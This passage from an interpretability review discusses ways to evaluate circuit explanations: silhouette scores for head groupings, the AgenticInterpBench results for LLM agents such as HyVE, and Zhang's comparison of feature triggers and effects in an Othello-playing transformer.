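In a good grouping, each head is close to the others in its group and far from heads outside it. A head's silhouette score is (*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*), where *a* is its average distance to its own group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group. For example, a head with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.4 scores 0.75. In GPT-2 small's Mary-and-John circuit, the average score was 0.21 for the published groups, 0.03 for the agent's groups and −0.28 for random ones.

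This test evaluates the groups but not their descriptions, so a perfect grouping could have entirely wrong labels. It also covers only attention heads. Haklay and colleagues left out greater-than, presumably because all of its heads belong to one group, leaving nothing to compare. A version for MLP layers could swap the input or output vectors of two neurons with the same label, but it would have to account for differences in range, because two neurons can both help with greater-than while covering different years.

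### Agents on models with known mechanisms

An alternative is to test agents on models whose mechanisms are known but not famous. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, built the benchmark AgenticInterpBench from 84 of the small transformers in InterpBench. The circuits contain 120 MLP layers and 43 attention heads. An agent receives the list of components and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs. It must give each component one of five tags, describe the component's role in words, and state the whole model's task.

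Their own agent, HyVE, observes a component, proposes a hypothesis and tests it with an intervention. If the test fails, HyVE tries again, up to three hypotheses in total. One of the models calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". HyVE found that the first MLP layer's output differed greatly between "x" and other tokens but hardly at all among the others. It predicted that swapping these outputs would make the model treat an "x" as another token, and vice versa. The swaps produced 97 and 99 per cent of the full effect.

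| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen 3 Coder 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct tags | 74% | 79% | 76% | 67% |
| Quality of descriptions (0 to 1) | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct task | 63% | 75% | 83% | 25% |
| Code that ran without errors | 52% | 93% | 80% | 62% |

The tag scores are less impressive than they look, because Qwen did little better than a rule that uses only the component's type. Three of the tags apply only to MLP layers and two only to attention heads. Calling every MLP layer a "mapper" (it transforms each position separately) and every head an "aggregator" (it summarises several positions) would be correct for 104 of the 163 components, or 64 per cent.

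Stating the right task is also weak evidence, because an agent can often infer it from the examples. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, using the same Claude model. It named the correct task as often as HyVE did, in 77 per cent of cases. But it ran an intervention in only 15 cases, relied on observation alone in 12, and didn't load the model in the other four.

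The descriptions are the most informative measure. Two language models graded them as wrong, partly correct or correct, and the researchers kept the lower grade. These grades agreed substantially with human ones. The best agent averaged only 0.59.

Removing HyVE's validation step lowered this score by only 0.01 to 0.07, so most of the quality came from the first hypothesis. Khan and colleagues still consider validation essential, and they are right, because without it a reader can't tell a lucky guess from an explanation supported by evidence. An agent that sees only the examples and the component names would be a useful extra baseline.

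In a sample of 17 components, the three stronger models' hypotheses nearly always followed from their observations, but the tests were weaker. One agent, studying a model that detects spam keywords, hypothesised that an MLP layer combined information from earlier tokens, then planned an ablation that didn't test this claim. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but almost half of its code failed to run. Claude's code was much more reliable, but its tests were less thorough.

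The benchmark ranking also didn't carry over to a normally trained model. Khan and colleagues tried HyVE on ten components that an earlier study had linked to adding three numbers in Llama 3 8B. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct, six of GPT-5.4's and one of Gemini's, although Gemini had the highest description score on the benchmark. Gemini often saw that a component's output pointed towards the answer and concluded that the component helped to produce it. Intervening on some of these components had little effect.

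### When a feature's trigger and its effect disagree

Text examples show when a feature is active, but not what the model does with it. Zhang (2026), in *Interpreting Othello-Playing Transformers via Sparse Dictionary Learning*, measured both for a six-layer transformer that predicts legal moves on a 6 × 6 board. The game's rules let researchers define labels exactly and work out what an intervention should do.

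Zhang trained transcoders and SAEs for every layer and then fitted a decision tree to each feature, using about 700 yes-or-no facts about the game to predict when the feature is active. Zhang scored each tree by F1, which combines the share of its predicted activations that are real with the share of real activations it predicts. In the first layer, the trees scored above 0.99 for 58.1 per cent of transcoder features, but in the last layer they did so for only 1.8 per cent. For SAEs, the share fell from 35.8 to 6.8 per cent. Part of the problem is the list of facts, since even a combination of 100 trees scored below 0.9 for 13 per cent of transcoder features and 20 per cent of SAE features.

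Some labels led to accurate predictions about interventions. Zhang swapped the activations of two first-layer features, one for "the current move is 32" and one for "the current move is 18". If the labels were right, the model should have stopped predicting moves that are legal only after 32 and started predicting the one that is legal only after 18. The probability of the moves legal only after 32 fell from 12.7 to 0.2 per cent, and the probability of the move legal only after 18 rose from 0.05 to 14.1 per cent.

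Another feature had an F1 score of 0.991, but its rule did not indicate its effect. When Zhang set the feature to zero at one point in the game, the probability of an illegal move fell from 19.6 to 6.2 per cent, and the total probability of legal moves rose from 75.1 to 91.4 per cent. The feature had been making the model worse at that point. All of these interventions used a single game, so they show that a feature with a precise trigger can have an unexpected effect, but not how often this happens.

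GPT-2's features raise the same difficulty, as with Goodfire's even-year feature, which is also active in phrases like "pros and cons". A difference between trigger and effect isn't always a contradiction. A feature that responds to odd years and raises even ones could simply help the model move on to the next number. It therefore helps to give each feature two labels, one for what activates it and one for what it does, and to test them separately:

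1. Record the feature's activation for every start year and on ordinary text, including weak activations. If the patterns differ, limit the first label to the prompts where it holds.
2. Write down how removing the feature should change the end years' probabilities for each start year.
3. Remove it from the original model and measure the actual changes.
4. If nothing changes, remove similar features together.

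The prediction should also be more accurate than one based on a simpler label. Suppose a feature in MLP 10 is active for start years 35 to 44 and seems to raise the years from 45 upwards. A simpler, vaguer label would be "raises all years after the start year". For start year 40, both labels predict that removing the feature will lower the years from 45 upwards. Only the simpler one predicts an equal drop for 41 to 44, so checking those four years can distinguish the two labels.
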